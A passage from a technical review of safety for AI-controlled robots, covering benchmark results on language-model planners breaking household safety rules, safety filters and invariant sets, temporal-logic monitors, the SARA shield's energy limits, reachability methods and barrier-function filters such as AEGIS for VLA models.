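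Risk can also build up when there is no single quantity to measure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that appear competent at each stage of a task while small errors in understanding, movement and contact compound. For example, a slightly crooked grasp on a jug may hold while the robot lifts it but slip when the robot pours. The paper uses the term "procedural safety" for keeping steps in order, maintaining their preconditions and keeping recovery possible throughout a task.

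### Harmless steps in the wrong order

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models follow safety rules when they control simulated household robots. In one run, the robot picked up a wine bottle and then caused a collision by opening an overhead cabinet while still holding the bottle. Either action could have been harmless on its own. Reversing the order doesn't always help, because an open cabinet may block the way to the bottle. In another case, the robot put a kettle of water on a stove too close to a phone. It should have removed the phone first or chosen another place for the kettle.

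In a third case, which the team also ran on a real Franka arm, the task was to heat corn in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. A safe plan removed the can first, and an unsafe plan skipped that step. The unsafe plan broke the same rule in the simulator and on the real arm. This shows that the planned steps correspond in the two settings, but not that the simulator predicts the arm's motion.

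In the first stage of the main experiments, language models wrote five plans for each of 91 long tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome, and a program checked the plans against the rules. In the second stage, the models chose actions in 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more physical detail. The program merged the five runs of each task into a tree and checked the rules on every branch.

| Model | Plans that succeed and are safe | Runs that succeed | Runs that are safe | Runs that succeed and are safe |
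|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7% | 60.2% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.8% | 54.7% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 58.0% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6% | 55.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

In almost 40 percent of its runs, DeepSeek V3.1 completed the task but broke a rule. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 16 percent.

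Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop between planning and execution to the details of low-level actions and to controllers without safety checks. Their figures can't establish this, because the two stages used different simulators and tasks.

GPT-5, working from text descriptions, broke no rule in 86.4 percent of runs on short tasks but in only 10.3 percent of runs on long ones. If each short task carried the same independent risk, the chance of breaking no rule would fall that low after about 15 tasks in a row. But the long tasks came from a different collection and had hazards placed along the route and at the goal, so length may not be the only cause. Gemma 3, a smaller model working from images, broke no rule in 87.6 percent of long runs, but it completed only 4.8 percent of them, and a robot that does little has few opportunities to break a rule.

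The study tested models that choose from a small set of ready-made actions, such as "open" and "pick up", instead of VLA models that output continuous motion. It also checked only sampled runs, so it can detect violations but cannot rule out others.

One follow-up test shows how a simple check can fail. In 100 runs of 20 tasks that involved moving a lit candle, GPT-5 never finished both successfully and safely. In one run, the robot carried the flame past a towel. The team then added a check that ran before each action and extinguished the candle if a flammable object was visible nearby. The check still failed in most of the tasks, partly because it missed flammable objects outside the camera's view. Extinguishing the candle would also be wrong in a task that needs it for light.

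### When checking one step is enough

An engineer could object that these checks merely tested for the wrong thing. The monitor should test whether the robot can still avoid harm from the next state, rather than whether that state is harmful. It would then never need to look more than one step ahead.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give this idea an exact form. They begin with the failure states, which must never occur. An invariant safe set contains no failure states, and in each of its states some permitted action keeps the system inside the set. They write Ω* for the largest such set and define the safe actions in a state s as

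A_safe(s) = {a : every possible next state lies in Ω*}

The filter passes any action in A_safe(s) and replaces every other action with one from A_safe(s). If the system starts inside Ω*, every action it takes keeps it there, so it can never reach a failure state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the corresponding conditions for safety filters in general. The system has to start inside the invariant set, and the filter has to reject every action that fails the test.

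For the arm and the wall, the set contains every state in which the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance (d ≥ v²/4). The same rule keeps a joint from overrunning its limit.

When the arm is 0.30 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, one more step at that speed takes it to 0.25 m. The filter allows this because the arm needs 1²/4 = 0.25 m to stop. A second step at the same speed would take it to 0.20 m, so the filter rejects that action and brakes. After one step of braking, the arm is at 0.2025 m and moving at 0.9 m/s. Since 0.9²/4 = 0.2025, it is exactly on the boundary of the set and can keep braking until it stops at the wall, even though this filter predicts no further ahead than the one that failed.

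The objection is correct that checking one step is enough if the state is complete and the set is invariant. The monitor then needn't predict long trajectories while the robot works. But computing the set still requires analysing sequences in advance. The rule d ≥ v²/4 comes from calculating how the arm would brake to a standstill from every state.

### How hard is the set to compute?

A single formula is enough for one arm moving in one direction. A seven-joint arm has 14 numbers in its state, an angle and a speed for each joint. A table with ten values for each number would have 10¹⁴ entries. Adding the position and velocity of one human hand, another six numbers, would raise this to 10²⁰.

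LaValle writes that no practical method can accurately determine whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximation methods are either too cautious or give no proper guarantee. The paper's method achieves safety without a time limit in two special cases, but by the paper's own account this is impossible in general.

Althoff, Althoff and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that so many states in a crowd could lead to an inevitable collision that a robot avoiding all of them would have to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and accept a certain risk. That may be reasonable if the collision would be a light bump, but it is harder to justify if the robot's arm is holding a knife.

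Oh and colleagues point to neural networks that approximate the set for systems too complex for exact numerical methods, including walking robots and manipulators. But an error in the approximation can let an unsafe action through, and their proof assumes a perfect filter. Engineers can also use a smaller invariant set, which is often easier to compute but blocks more harmless actions. One way to get such a set is to let the robot move only while it has a guaranteed way to stay safe.

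In the same paper, Oh and colleagues address the common worry that a filter reduces task performance. They prove that a policy trained by trial and error behind a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. In their simulated tests, robots with a filter broke no safety constraint during training and performed at least as well as those without one. The proof doesn't cover a VLA model that learned by imitation and only later received a filter. They cite earlier studies in which policies that didn't account for a filter kept attempting unsafe actions, causing back-and-forth motion.

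### Rules that need memory

Checking one step also requires a complete state, which may have to include more than positions and velocities. A camera can't see a can inside a closed microwave, so the monitor has to keep a record that the can is there. Other facts may leave no visible trace. A knife that has cut raw chicken can look the same before and after the robot rinses it, but only the rinsed knife may touch the salad.

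A developer can make the one-step check work again by adding the missing fact to the state, in this case whether the robot has rinsed the knife since it cut the chicken. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) notes that one could always add the entire history to the state, but that this would be inefficient. In practice, somebody has to decide beforehand which facts matter.

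Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its main operators are "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U). In SENTINEL, the rule that a dangerous appliance must not stay on forever reads

G(on → F off)

which means that whenever the appliance is on, it must be off at some later point. Another rule says that an unplugged appliance must stay off until someone plugs it in again.

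A rule is either kept or broken, but a robustness score also measures by how much. So and colleagues use a standard definition, under which a score of zero or more means that the trajectory satisfies the rule:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "q until r" takes the highest value, over all steps t, of min(r at step t, lowest q before step t).

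Suppose the knife has cut chicken and must stay at least 10 cm from the salad until it has been at least 2 cm under water. Then q is the distance to the salad minus 10 cm, and r is the depth under water minus 2 cm. A negative depth means the knife is above the water.

| Step | Distance to salad | q | Depth under water | r | min(r, lowest earlier q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 cm | 30 | −20 cm | −22 | −22 |
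| 2 | 25 cm | 15 | −15 cm | −17 | −17 |
| 3 | 14 cm | 4 | −10 cm | −12 | −12 |
| 4 | 30 cm | 20 | 5 cm | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 cm | −5 | −30 cm | −32 | −32 |

The highest value in the last column is 3, so the robot follows the rule with 3 cm to spare. It is allowed to approach the salad at step 5 because it rinsed the knife at step 4.

If the robot swaps steps 3 and 5, it approaches the salad before rinsing the knife. The value at step 4 becomes min(3, −5) = −5, which is now the highest, so the robot breaks the rule by 5 cm. The knife passes through the same five positions in both orders, so a monitor that checks only the current position cannot distinguish them.

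Taking the lower of two values makes sense only if their units are comparable, so a rule that combines centimetres with newtons needs scaling factors. These change the size of the score but not its sign. A monitor that runs during the task shouldn't raise an alarm at every negative score. After the first three steps in the table, the score is −12 because the robot hasn't rinsed the knife yet, but nothing has gone wrong. The monitor should raise an alarm only if the unrinsed knife comes within 10 cm of the salad.

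### Duties that a robot can put off forever

Rules containing "eventually" create another problem. The monitor could allow any action that leaves the robot able to fulfil its duty, but this can fail, as So and colleagues show with a two-state system. Suppose the states are "oven on" and "oven off", and the robot must eventually turn the oven off. It can always do this in one step, so the monitor always allows it to wait. The robot can therefore wait forever and leave the oven on.

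They solve this by adding a timer to the state, which counts down by one at each step. The robot must fulfil its duty before the timer passes zero. If the timer starts at 3 with the oven on, the robot may wait two steps, but its third action must turn the oven off. In their test with a small drone, a filter that enforced only safety kept the drone safe but let it break the full rule. A filter for the full rule prevented this.

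Deadlines would also help when checking recorded runs. In one of SENTINEL's example tasks, the goal is to have the oven on with a saucepan on top, while a safety rule requires any oven that is on to be turned off eventually. A recording that ends at the goal breaks this rule, even if the robot would have turned the oven off a minute later. Zhan and colleagues give "off within 10 minutes" as an example of a timed rule, but they left such rules out of their tests because the simulators don't model time accurately enough.

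### Getting the rules right

Someone has to translate a safety rule from ordinary language into logic before a monitor can enforce it. When Zhan and colleagues gave this task to language models, 71 percent of GPT-5.5's translations and 84 percent of DeepSeek V3.1's were equivalent to the experts' versions. GPT-5 correctly translated 99 percent of the rules about order but only 37 percent of the rules about forbidden states. Conditional prohibitions, such as keeping paper away from a stove while it is on, were especially difficult. A monitor with a mistranslated rule would enforce the wrong behaviour, so a person should review each formula.

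Correct formulas are worth the effort. Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 revise its actions up to three times, using either the violations found by the logic checker or comments from a second copy of the model acting as judge. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the checker and 5.2 with the judge, while task success improved by about the same amount. The judge recognised 95 percent of the safe runs, but in nearly 83 percent of the unsafe ones it missed the danger or flagged the wrong part.

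## How can a robot always keep a safe way to stop?

A robot can stay safe by taking a step only if it will still have a manoeuvre afterwards that ends in a safe state. It doesn't need to compute every state from which safety is possible. The manoeuvre is called a failsafe trajectory, and for an arm bolted to a table it usually means braking to a standstill.

The SARA shield by Thumm and colleagues works on this principle. Whenever the policy issues an action, the shield turns it into an intended trajectory towards the action's target. It then repeats the following cycle, 167 times a second on the team's test arm:

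1. Take one control step of the intended trajectory and append a braking manoeuvre that ends at a standstill.
2. Compute the space that each robot link will fill during the step and the braking, and the space that each part of a person's body could reach in the same time.
3. Approve the plan if these spaces never overlap, or if the arm would be moving gently enough wherever they do.
4. Execute the one step if the plan passes. Otherwise, execute the braking manoeuvre from the last approved plan.

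Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and must not touch anyone. Each control step lasts 50 milliseconds. Completing one step and then braking takes 0.55 seconds. In that time the arm travels 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 m, and a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.88 m. The shield therefore allows the step if the two are at least 1.18 m apart.

The plan passes the check when the gap is 1.20 m. If the person then comes forward at full speed, the gap shrinks to 1.07 m by the next check, and a new plan fails. The arm then carries out the braking manoeuvre it already has, which uses up at most 1.05 m of the gap and leaves at least 2 cm. More frequent checks let the arm work slightly closer to people. Checking every 6 milliseconds reduces the required distance from 1.18 to 1.07 m.

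### Why the safety lasts

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* introduced the shield that SARA extends. The 2022 paper claims safety for an unlimited time, although each check looks ahead only to the next standstill. The argument is an induction:

- The arm starts at rest, and staying at rest is an approved plan.
- Suppose the arm has an approved plan at some step. If the next plan passes, the arm executes its first step, and the rest of that plan brings it to a standstill. If the next plan fails, the arm continues with the old one, which also ends at a standstill.
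- Either way, the arm still has an approved plan at the following step, and the same reasoning applies again.

The proof does not depend on the policy, so the policy can be a VLA model whose behaviour nobody can predict. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the arm and the people near it, and it applies to a real room only under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How it can fail |
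|---|---|---|
| Standing still is safe | Every plan ends there | The arm has trapped a hand |
| No body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | It limits where a person could be | Somebody reaches out quickly |
| Measured positions have a known maximum error and delay | The shield enlarges the person's region by both | A camera overlooks the person |
| The arm follows its commands within a known error | It determines the space the arm fills | Worn brakes, an unexpectedly heavy load |
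| People don't move into a harmful contact | The shield counts only the robot's energy | Somebody trips and falls against the arm |
| The shield has a model of every fixed surface | It determines where a hand could get trapped | Somebody moves a cupboard |

Violating an assumption can use up the safety margin or remove the protection. In the example, a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 1.10 m instead of 0.88 m, so it could reach the arm before the arm stops, though the arm would be moving slowly by then. If the camera misses the person entirely, the shield has no region to avoid, and the arm continues at full speed. Thumm and colleagues met the measurement assumption with a motion-tracking system in a laboratory, which a household robot would not have.

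### How much energy may the arm carry?

An arm that hands over tools has to touch people. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes an earlier version of the shield that slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact. SARA instead limits the arm's kinetic energy, with separate limits for trapped and free body parts.

To decide which limit applies, SARA checks whether a body part could be trapped against a fixed surface, as described earlier, or between two robot links. It also combines body parts that could touch each other, because a gap too wide to trap one hand can trap two stacked hands. It uses the 95th percentile of the population for the thickness of each body part and assumes that someone tells the system about larger people.

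For a contact with link i, the shield calculates the energy as

T = ½ q̇ᵀ Eᵢ M Eᵢ q̇

Here q̇ and M are the joint speeds and inertias, as before. Eᵢ removes the joints beyond the link, since their motion doesn't move it. This formula doesn't require a contact direction, unlike the exact mass formula, but it includes energy that a glancing blow would not transfer.

| Body part | Blunt, trapped or free | Edge, trapped | Edge, free | Wedge, free |
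|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J | 2.0 J |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J | 0.5 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J | 0.5 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J | 0.11 J |

If the robot arm has an effective mass of 4.3 kg, a gripper with edges may approach a trapped hand at up to 0.10 m/s and a free hand at up to 0.42 m/s. Testing whether the hand is trapped therefore lets the robot move about four times as fast when the hand is free.

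Oddly, the table's energy limit for a wedge striking a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt part. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, which aims to prevent pain, while the limits for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage. A contact within the wedge limit could therefore hurt considerably. Thumm and colleagues also assume that human skin resembles the animal dew claws used in those experiments.

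### What the experiments found

To measure how much work the arm could do, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated the arm doing a pick-and-place motion among the recorded people and calculated how much of the motion it would have completed compared with an arm without a filter.

| Method | Motion completed (blunt gripper) | Proven safe under the assumptions |
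|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 7% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 65% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass | 83% | No |
| SARA, treating every contact as trapping | 82% | Yes |
| SARA | 93% | Yes |

With people working beside it, a real arm completed 94 percent of its motion using SARA and 56 percent when it stopped at the last moment. These results agree well with the simulation, although the recorded people had no moving robot to avoid. The arm followed a fixed path in both cases, so the figures provide little evidence about the erratic motion that a learned policy might request.

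For a blunt gripper, distinguishing trapped from free contact raises the reported figure from 82 to 93 percent. This is puzzling because the limits for the two kinds of contact are identical, so the distinction should make no difference. The gain is easier to explain for sharp grippers, where the figures are almost the same.

To test contacts that trap a body part, the team also drove the arm against a force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four gripper shapes and five simulated body parts. None of the 100 peak forces exceeded its limit. The team entered the simulated person's position by hand, so the tests covered the energy limits and the arm's braking but not the tracking of people.

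To test free contact, the team had the arm strike a pendulum of 1.1 to 6.1 kg and calculated the energy the pendulum received from how high it swung. This was always less than the arm's limit, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 J. Thumm and colleagues take this as evidence that the arm's own energy stayed within the limit. However, the test is much weaker evidence than the force measurements, because the pendulum receives only part of the arm's energy. If the two have equal mass and don't bounce apart, it receives a quarter, and the team suspects that its collisions were less elastic than it had assumed.

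### Braking along an action chunk

SARA's planner accepts one target at a time and plans for the arm to stop there. With an action chunk, the arm would have to halt at every action or skip some. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) solves this by fitting one smooth trajectory through the actions the robot is about to execute. Its filter, PACS, then checks the next step and the braking manoeuvre as SARA does. In three simulated tasks, PACS completed 69 percent of runs without permitting contact, compared with 70 percent when the filter never intervened and 41 percent when it planned each action separately.

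They also tested the filter on a real Franka arm. SmolVLA, a small VLA model, took blocks from a moving hand in 77 percent of runs without the filter and 80 percent with it. Across all tests on the arm, average success was 79 percent without the filter and 80 percent with it. The robot broke the safety condition 56 percent of the time without the filter and never with it. The filter enforces this condition, which covers possible contacts as well as actual ones, so the 56 percent is not a collision rate.

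Staying on the path matters because an imitation policy has learned only from states near its demonstrations. In a sorting task with a person working beside the arm, PACS succeeded in 80 percent of runs, compared with 43 percent for a barrier filter, which steers the arm away from people. The policies received images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm did not give them unfamiliar inputs. However, when the arm brakes on its path, an obstacle that never moves can block it indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

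### Computing the safe states in advance

Failsafe braking rejects some states from which the arm could still escape, for example by swerving. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds every state from which safety is possible, including those. It assigns each state x a value:

V(x) = min( l(x), max_u min_w V(x′) )

The margin l(x) is positive in acceptable states, u is the robot's action, w is a disturbance such as a person's movement, and x′ is the next state. V is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot takes the best possible actions against the worst possible disturbances. The robot can stay safe if V is at least zero.

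For the arm and the wall in the previous section, the margin is the distance d, and the value is V = d − v²/4. At a distance of 0.30 m and a speed of 1 m/s, V is 0.05 m. If the arm keeps its speed for one 50-millisecond step, V falls to zero. If it brakes, it reaches 0.2525 m and 0.9 m/s, where V is still 0.05 m. Braking is the best action here, and it preserves the value, as the formula requires.

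In continuous time, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the equation

∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0

where f describes how the state changes. Software solves it backwards in time from the failure states. This form covers failure at one chosen moment, and an additional minimum extends it to the whole period. The solution also gives the safest action in each state.

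The usual method calculates V on a grid. With k points for each of n state variables, the computing time grows as kⁿ, according to *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015). *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) solved a problem with four variables and 31 grid points per variable in 54 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots. An arm with two joints also has four variables, two for each joint. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of grid points, the calculation would take 52 seconds for three joints, 14 hours for four, and over a million years for seven.

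*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that grid methods are practical only for systems with fewer than six variables. Splitting a system into smaller parts can help, and Bansal and colleagues report results for a drone with ten variables. A robot arm is harder to split because each joint's motion affects the others.

Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate values on test problems with up to 80 variables, which would be enough for an arm and a person. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses a learned value to guard a robot hand, either switching abruptly to a safe action or gradually adjusting the policy's action. These approximations keep the exact method's guarantee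 only if someone separately checks their errors.

### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter avoids the grid by searching for a safe plan from the current state only. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, state the problem as follows:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖²
subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, T − 1, and x_T in S_f

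The first condition keeps the plan physically possible, and the second keeps it within all limits. The last requires the plan to end after T steps in S_f, a small set of states, such as standstill, where a simple controller can keep the robot safe. The robot executes only the first action, u₀, and solves the problem again at the next step. The filter passes the policy's own action unchanged if a safe plan is still available after that action.

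This filter can intervene more gently than SARA. Suppose the arm is 0.27 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, and the policy's next action would keep it at that speed. The arm would then be 0.22 m from the wall but need 0.25 m to stop. SARA would brake fully, at 2 m/s². A predictive filter with a horizon of 0.6 seconds would brake at about 1.2 m/s², just enough to keep a full stop possible afterwards. A shorter horizon would make the filter stricter. With 0.3 seconds, the arm could never exceed 0.6 m/s, because it must be able to stop within the horizon.

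The induction argument works here too, because the rest of the old plan is still available after each step. When the solver finds no new plan, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) follows the old one to its end.

A 12-step plan for seven joints contains 84 motor commands, and one for 14 joints contains 168. In a typical solver, the work per iteration grows with roughly the cube of the number of joints, so doubling the joints takes about eight times as much work. That is still far less than a grid would require, but an arm's equations are nonlinear, and Schoellig and colleagues note that this makes the problem nonconvex. A solver may therefore take too long or miss a plan that exists.

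| | Failsafe braking | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | Set limits on errors and human speed | Calculate a value for every grid point | Find a small set of safe final states |
| Work at each step | Check one manoeuvre | Look up one value | Solve a planning problem |
| Growth with the number of joints | Roughly proportional | Exponential | Roughly cubic per solver iteration |
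| States it permits | Those where this manoeuvre is safe | All those where safety is possible | Those where the solver finds a safe plan |

For an arm near people, failsafe braking is the most practical of the three. SARA's full check, which includes calculating the person's possible positions, took 0.41 milliseconds on average, and PACS needed 0.20 milliseconds per safety step. The predictive filter is more useful where braking in a straight line is a poor way to avoid danger, such as on a racetrack. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applied it in that setting.

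### When stopping is dangerous

All these guarantees depend on a safe final state, but for some tasks standing still isn't safe. An arm that stops with a hand trapped under it keeps pressing. SARA's limit of 0.49 J for a blunt contact corresponds to a peak force of about 270 N on the hand, if the tissue has the standard stiffness of 75 N/mm. If the arm locks its joints at that peak, the force stays there, at almost twice the 140 N limit for sustained pressure.

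In this model, backing off by 2 mm would bring the force below the limit. If the robot could trap someone, its failsafe trajectory therefore has to include a retreat or a release. Thumm and colleagues handle sustained force with a separate reaction, which a force sensor on the gripper triggered within 100 milliseconds in their tests. The robot would need another way to detect a collision at the elbow.

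If a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, braking can cause harm. When the pan decelerates at a rate a, the surface of the oil tilts until its slope is a/g, where g is 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s², the oil in a pan 28 cm wide rises by about 3 cm at the front rim, and sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the rise to 0.7 cm, but an arm moving at 1 m/s then needs 1 m to stop instead of 0.25 m. The shield would have to use the gentler braking in its check, and the arm would have to stay farther from people or move more slowly.

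Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a robot that puts a fork into a person's mouth. They limited the robot's energy to 0.001 J, used a printed face for the measured runs, and separately demonstrated the robot feeding a real person. If the robot stops with the fork in the person's mouth, the person can still be hurt by turning their head. The proof excludes this case by assumption.

A humanoid poses a more basic problem because it needs power to stand. In a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried in 2026, a safety engineer warns that a humanoid that loses power could fall and crush someone. The report describes models approaching 200 pounds (91 kg). If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 550 J, over a thousand times SARA's limit for a hand. A walking robot's failsafe trajectory therefore has to end in a balanced stance with the motors on, which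 the robot cannot hold if its power is cut.

Neura Robotics says that after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. This would reduce the area in which the robot could hit someone, but a controlled collapse presumably needs some working motors, so it may not work if the robot loses all power.

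Dexmate's robot has a wheeled base instead of legs, with the battery and electronics inside the base, and the company's co-founder says the robot will not fall. A low centre of mass lets a robot brake harder without tipping. If the wheels extend 0.3 m in front of the centre of mass, the robot starts to tip when it brakes at about 3.3 m/s² with that centre 0.9 m high, and at about 7.4 m/s² with it 0.4 m high. A heavy load on an outstretched arm would reduce this margin.

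The report gives no test data for either design, only the companies' statements. It also says that manufacturers know of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid, but few of these robots work among people yet, and one in a car-parts factory works inside a cage. Nvidia's new safety system for humanoids stops the robot when its sensors detect a hazard, which helps only if the robot can stop without falling.

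## How does a barrier filter correct an unsafe action?

A barrier filter can change the arm's direction as well as its speed, whereas failsafe braking keeps the arm on its path. The filter limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle and lowers that limit as the gap closes, but doesn't restrict sideways motion.

### The barrier condition

The filter needs a control barrier function h, which gives each state a number: positive if the state is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For a gripper near a glass, h can simply be the clearance between them. The filter permits an action only if

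ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the developer chooses. With α = 10 per second, the clearance can shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s when 5 cm remain and 0.1 m/s when 1 cm remains.

If the gripper always approaches at the highest permitted speed, the clearance follows

h(t) = h(0) e^(−αt)

The value of h falls from 5 cm to 1.8 cm in a tenth of a second but never reaches zero. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant safe set, as long as the robot can always carry out an action that meets the condition. The apple-harvesting robot described earlier applies the same rule to its joint limits, with α = 5.

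Software applies the condition at intervals, so α must suit the control rate. At 20 checks a second, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 2.5 cm of the 5 cm to the glass before the next check. At 5 checks a second, it would travel 10 cm and hit the glass.

### Finding the nearest permitted action

Usually many actions meet the condition. The filter finds the one closest to the policy's by solving a quadratic program:

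minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²
subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

The state is x and the action is u. If the policy's own action meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the best action that meets the condition. Because the program minimises a sum of squares and the condition is linear in u, there is only one such action, and a solver can find it within milliseconds.

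Suppose the glass is 5 cm straight ahead, and the policy commands 0.8 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and keeps the sideways speed. This turns the gripper's direction of motion from 21° to 31° away from straight ahead, so the gripper begins to curve around the glass without a planned detour.

If the policy commands only forward motion, the filter adds no sideways motion. The gripper slowly approaches the glass and stays there as long as the policy keeps commanding forward motion.

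### When the motors cannot keep up

The permitted speed is v = αh, so a gripper that follows this limit must brake at αv. At 0.5 m/s and α = 10, that is 5 m/s². The table shows what happens if the arm can brake at only 2 m/s².

| Clearance | Permitted speed | Braking needed to follow the limit | Impact speed when braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.0 m/s | 10 m/s² | 0.77 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.5 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.22 m/s |
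| 4 cm | 0.4 m/s | 4 m/s² | None, the arm stops at the glass |
| 2 cm | 0.2 m/s | 2 m/s² | None |

At a clearance of 5 cm, the filter allows a speed at which the arm needs 6.25 cm to stop. The arm therefore hits the glass, even though every action up to that point met the condition.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) defines h as a control barrier function only if, in every state, some input meets the condition. The definition allows inputs of any size, but for a real arm, the guarantee holds only if an input that meets the condition is always available within the motors' limits.

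The simplest remedy is a smaller α. If the arm never moves faster than 0.5 m/s, α = 4 keeps the required braking at or below 2 m/s², but the arm may then approach at only 0.2 m/s when 5 cm remain. A better choice for h is d − v²/4 from the previous section, which already allows for the stopping distance. Full braking keeps this value constant, so the arm can always meet the condition. At 5 cm, it may move at up to 0.45 m/s. The filter then has to choose accelerations, whereas the filters for VLA models described below choose velocities and rely on the low-level controller to follow them closely.

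### AEGIS: from a camera image to a barrier

A VLA model receives images, but a barrier function needs distances. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, bridge this gap with a filter called AEGIS. At the start of a task, it goes through these steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object that the robot is most likely to hit, such as "red milk carton".
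2. An object detector finds the named object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two cameras turn its pixels into points in space.
4. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and lies between the two. As the gripper moves, the program also tilts this plane to keep it there. Solving the program takes 0.36 milliseconds, and the filter corrects actions 20 times a second with α = 10.

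Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The second assumption can fail because their clean-up step discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre, which may remove the neck of a bottle along with the noise.

SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark built to test the filter, has 16 household tasks. Each task comes in two versions, one with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the arm's way. The robot attempts each version 50 times, with the objects in varying positions. The policy tested was π0.5, the successor to π0.

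| Permitted gripper motion | Runs without a collision, no filter | With AEGIS | Task success, no filter | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Task success rose because collisions had often ruined the task, for example when a toppled obstacle hid the target. Tasks with several stages were an exception, with success falling from 54.3 to 46.3 percent when the gripper could also rotate. Hu and colleagues report that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, where the policy behaves erratically and may not recover.

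### Guarding the forearm and following moving objects

AEGIS guards only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same program, which takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99 percent of steps. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded.

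The filter also tracks a moving hazard. Every five control steps, it uses optical flow to measure how far small patches of the camera image have shifted, then moves the hazard's ellipsoid accordingly. It doesn't update the ellipsoid's shape or orientation.

Agarwal simulated 624 runs for each of six kinds of hazard motion. Moving hazards travelled at 5 cm/s. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision.

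| Motion of the hazard | Collisions, no filter | AEGIS | Five ellipsoids | Safe success, no filter | AEGIS | Five ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 22.8% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Circle, 25 mm radius | 78.9% | 38.1% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| One way, 50 mm | 72.8% | 42.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 39.4% | 44.1% |
| One way, 150 mm | 53.0% | 40.2% | 24.5% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 49.0% |
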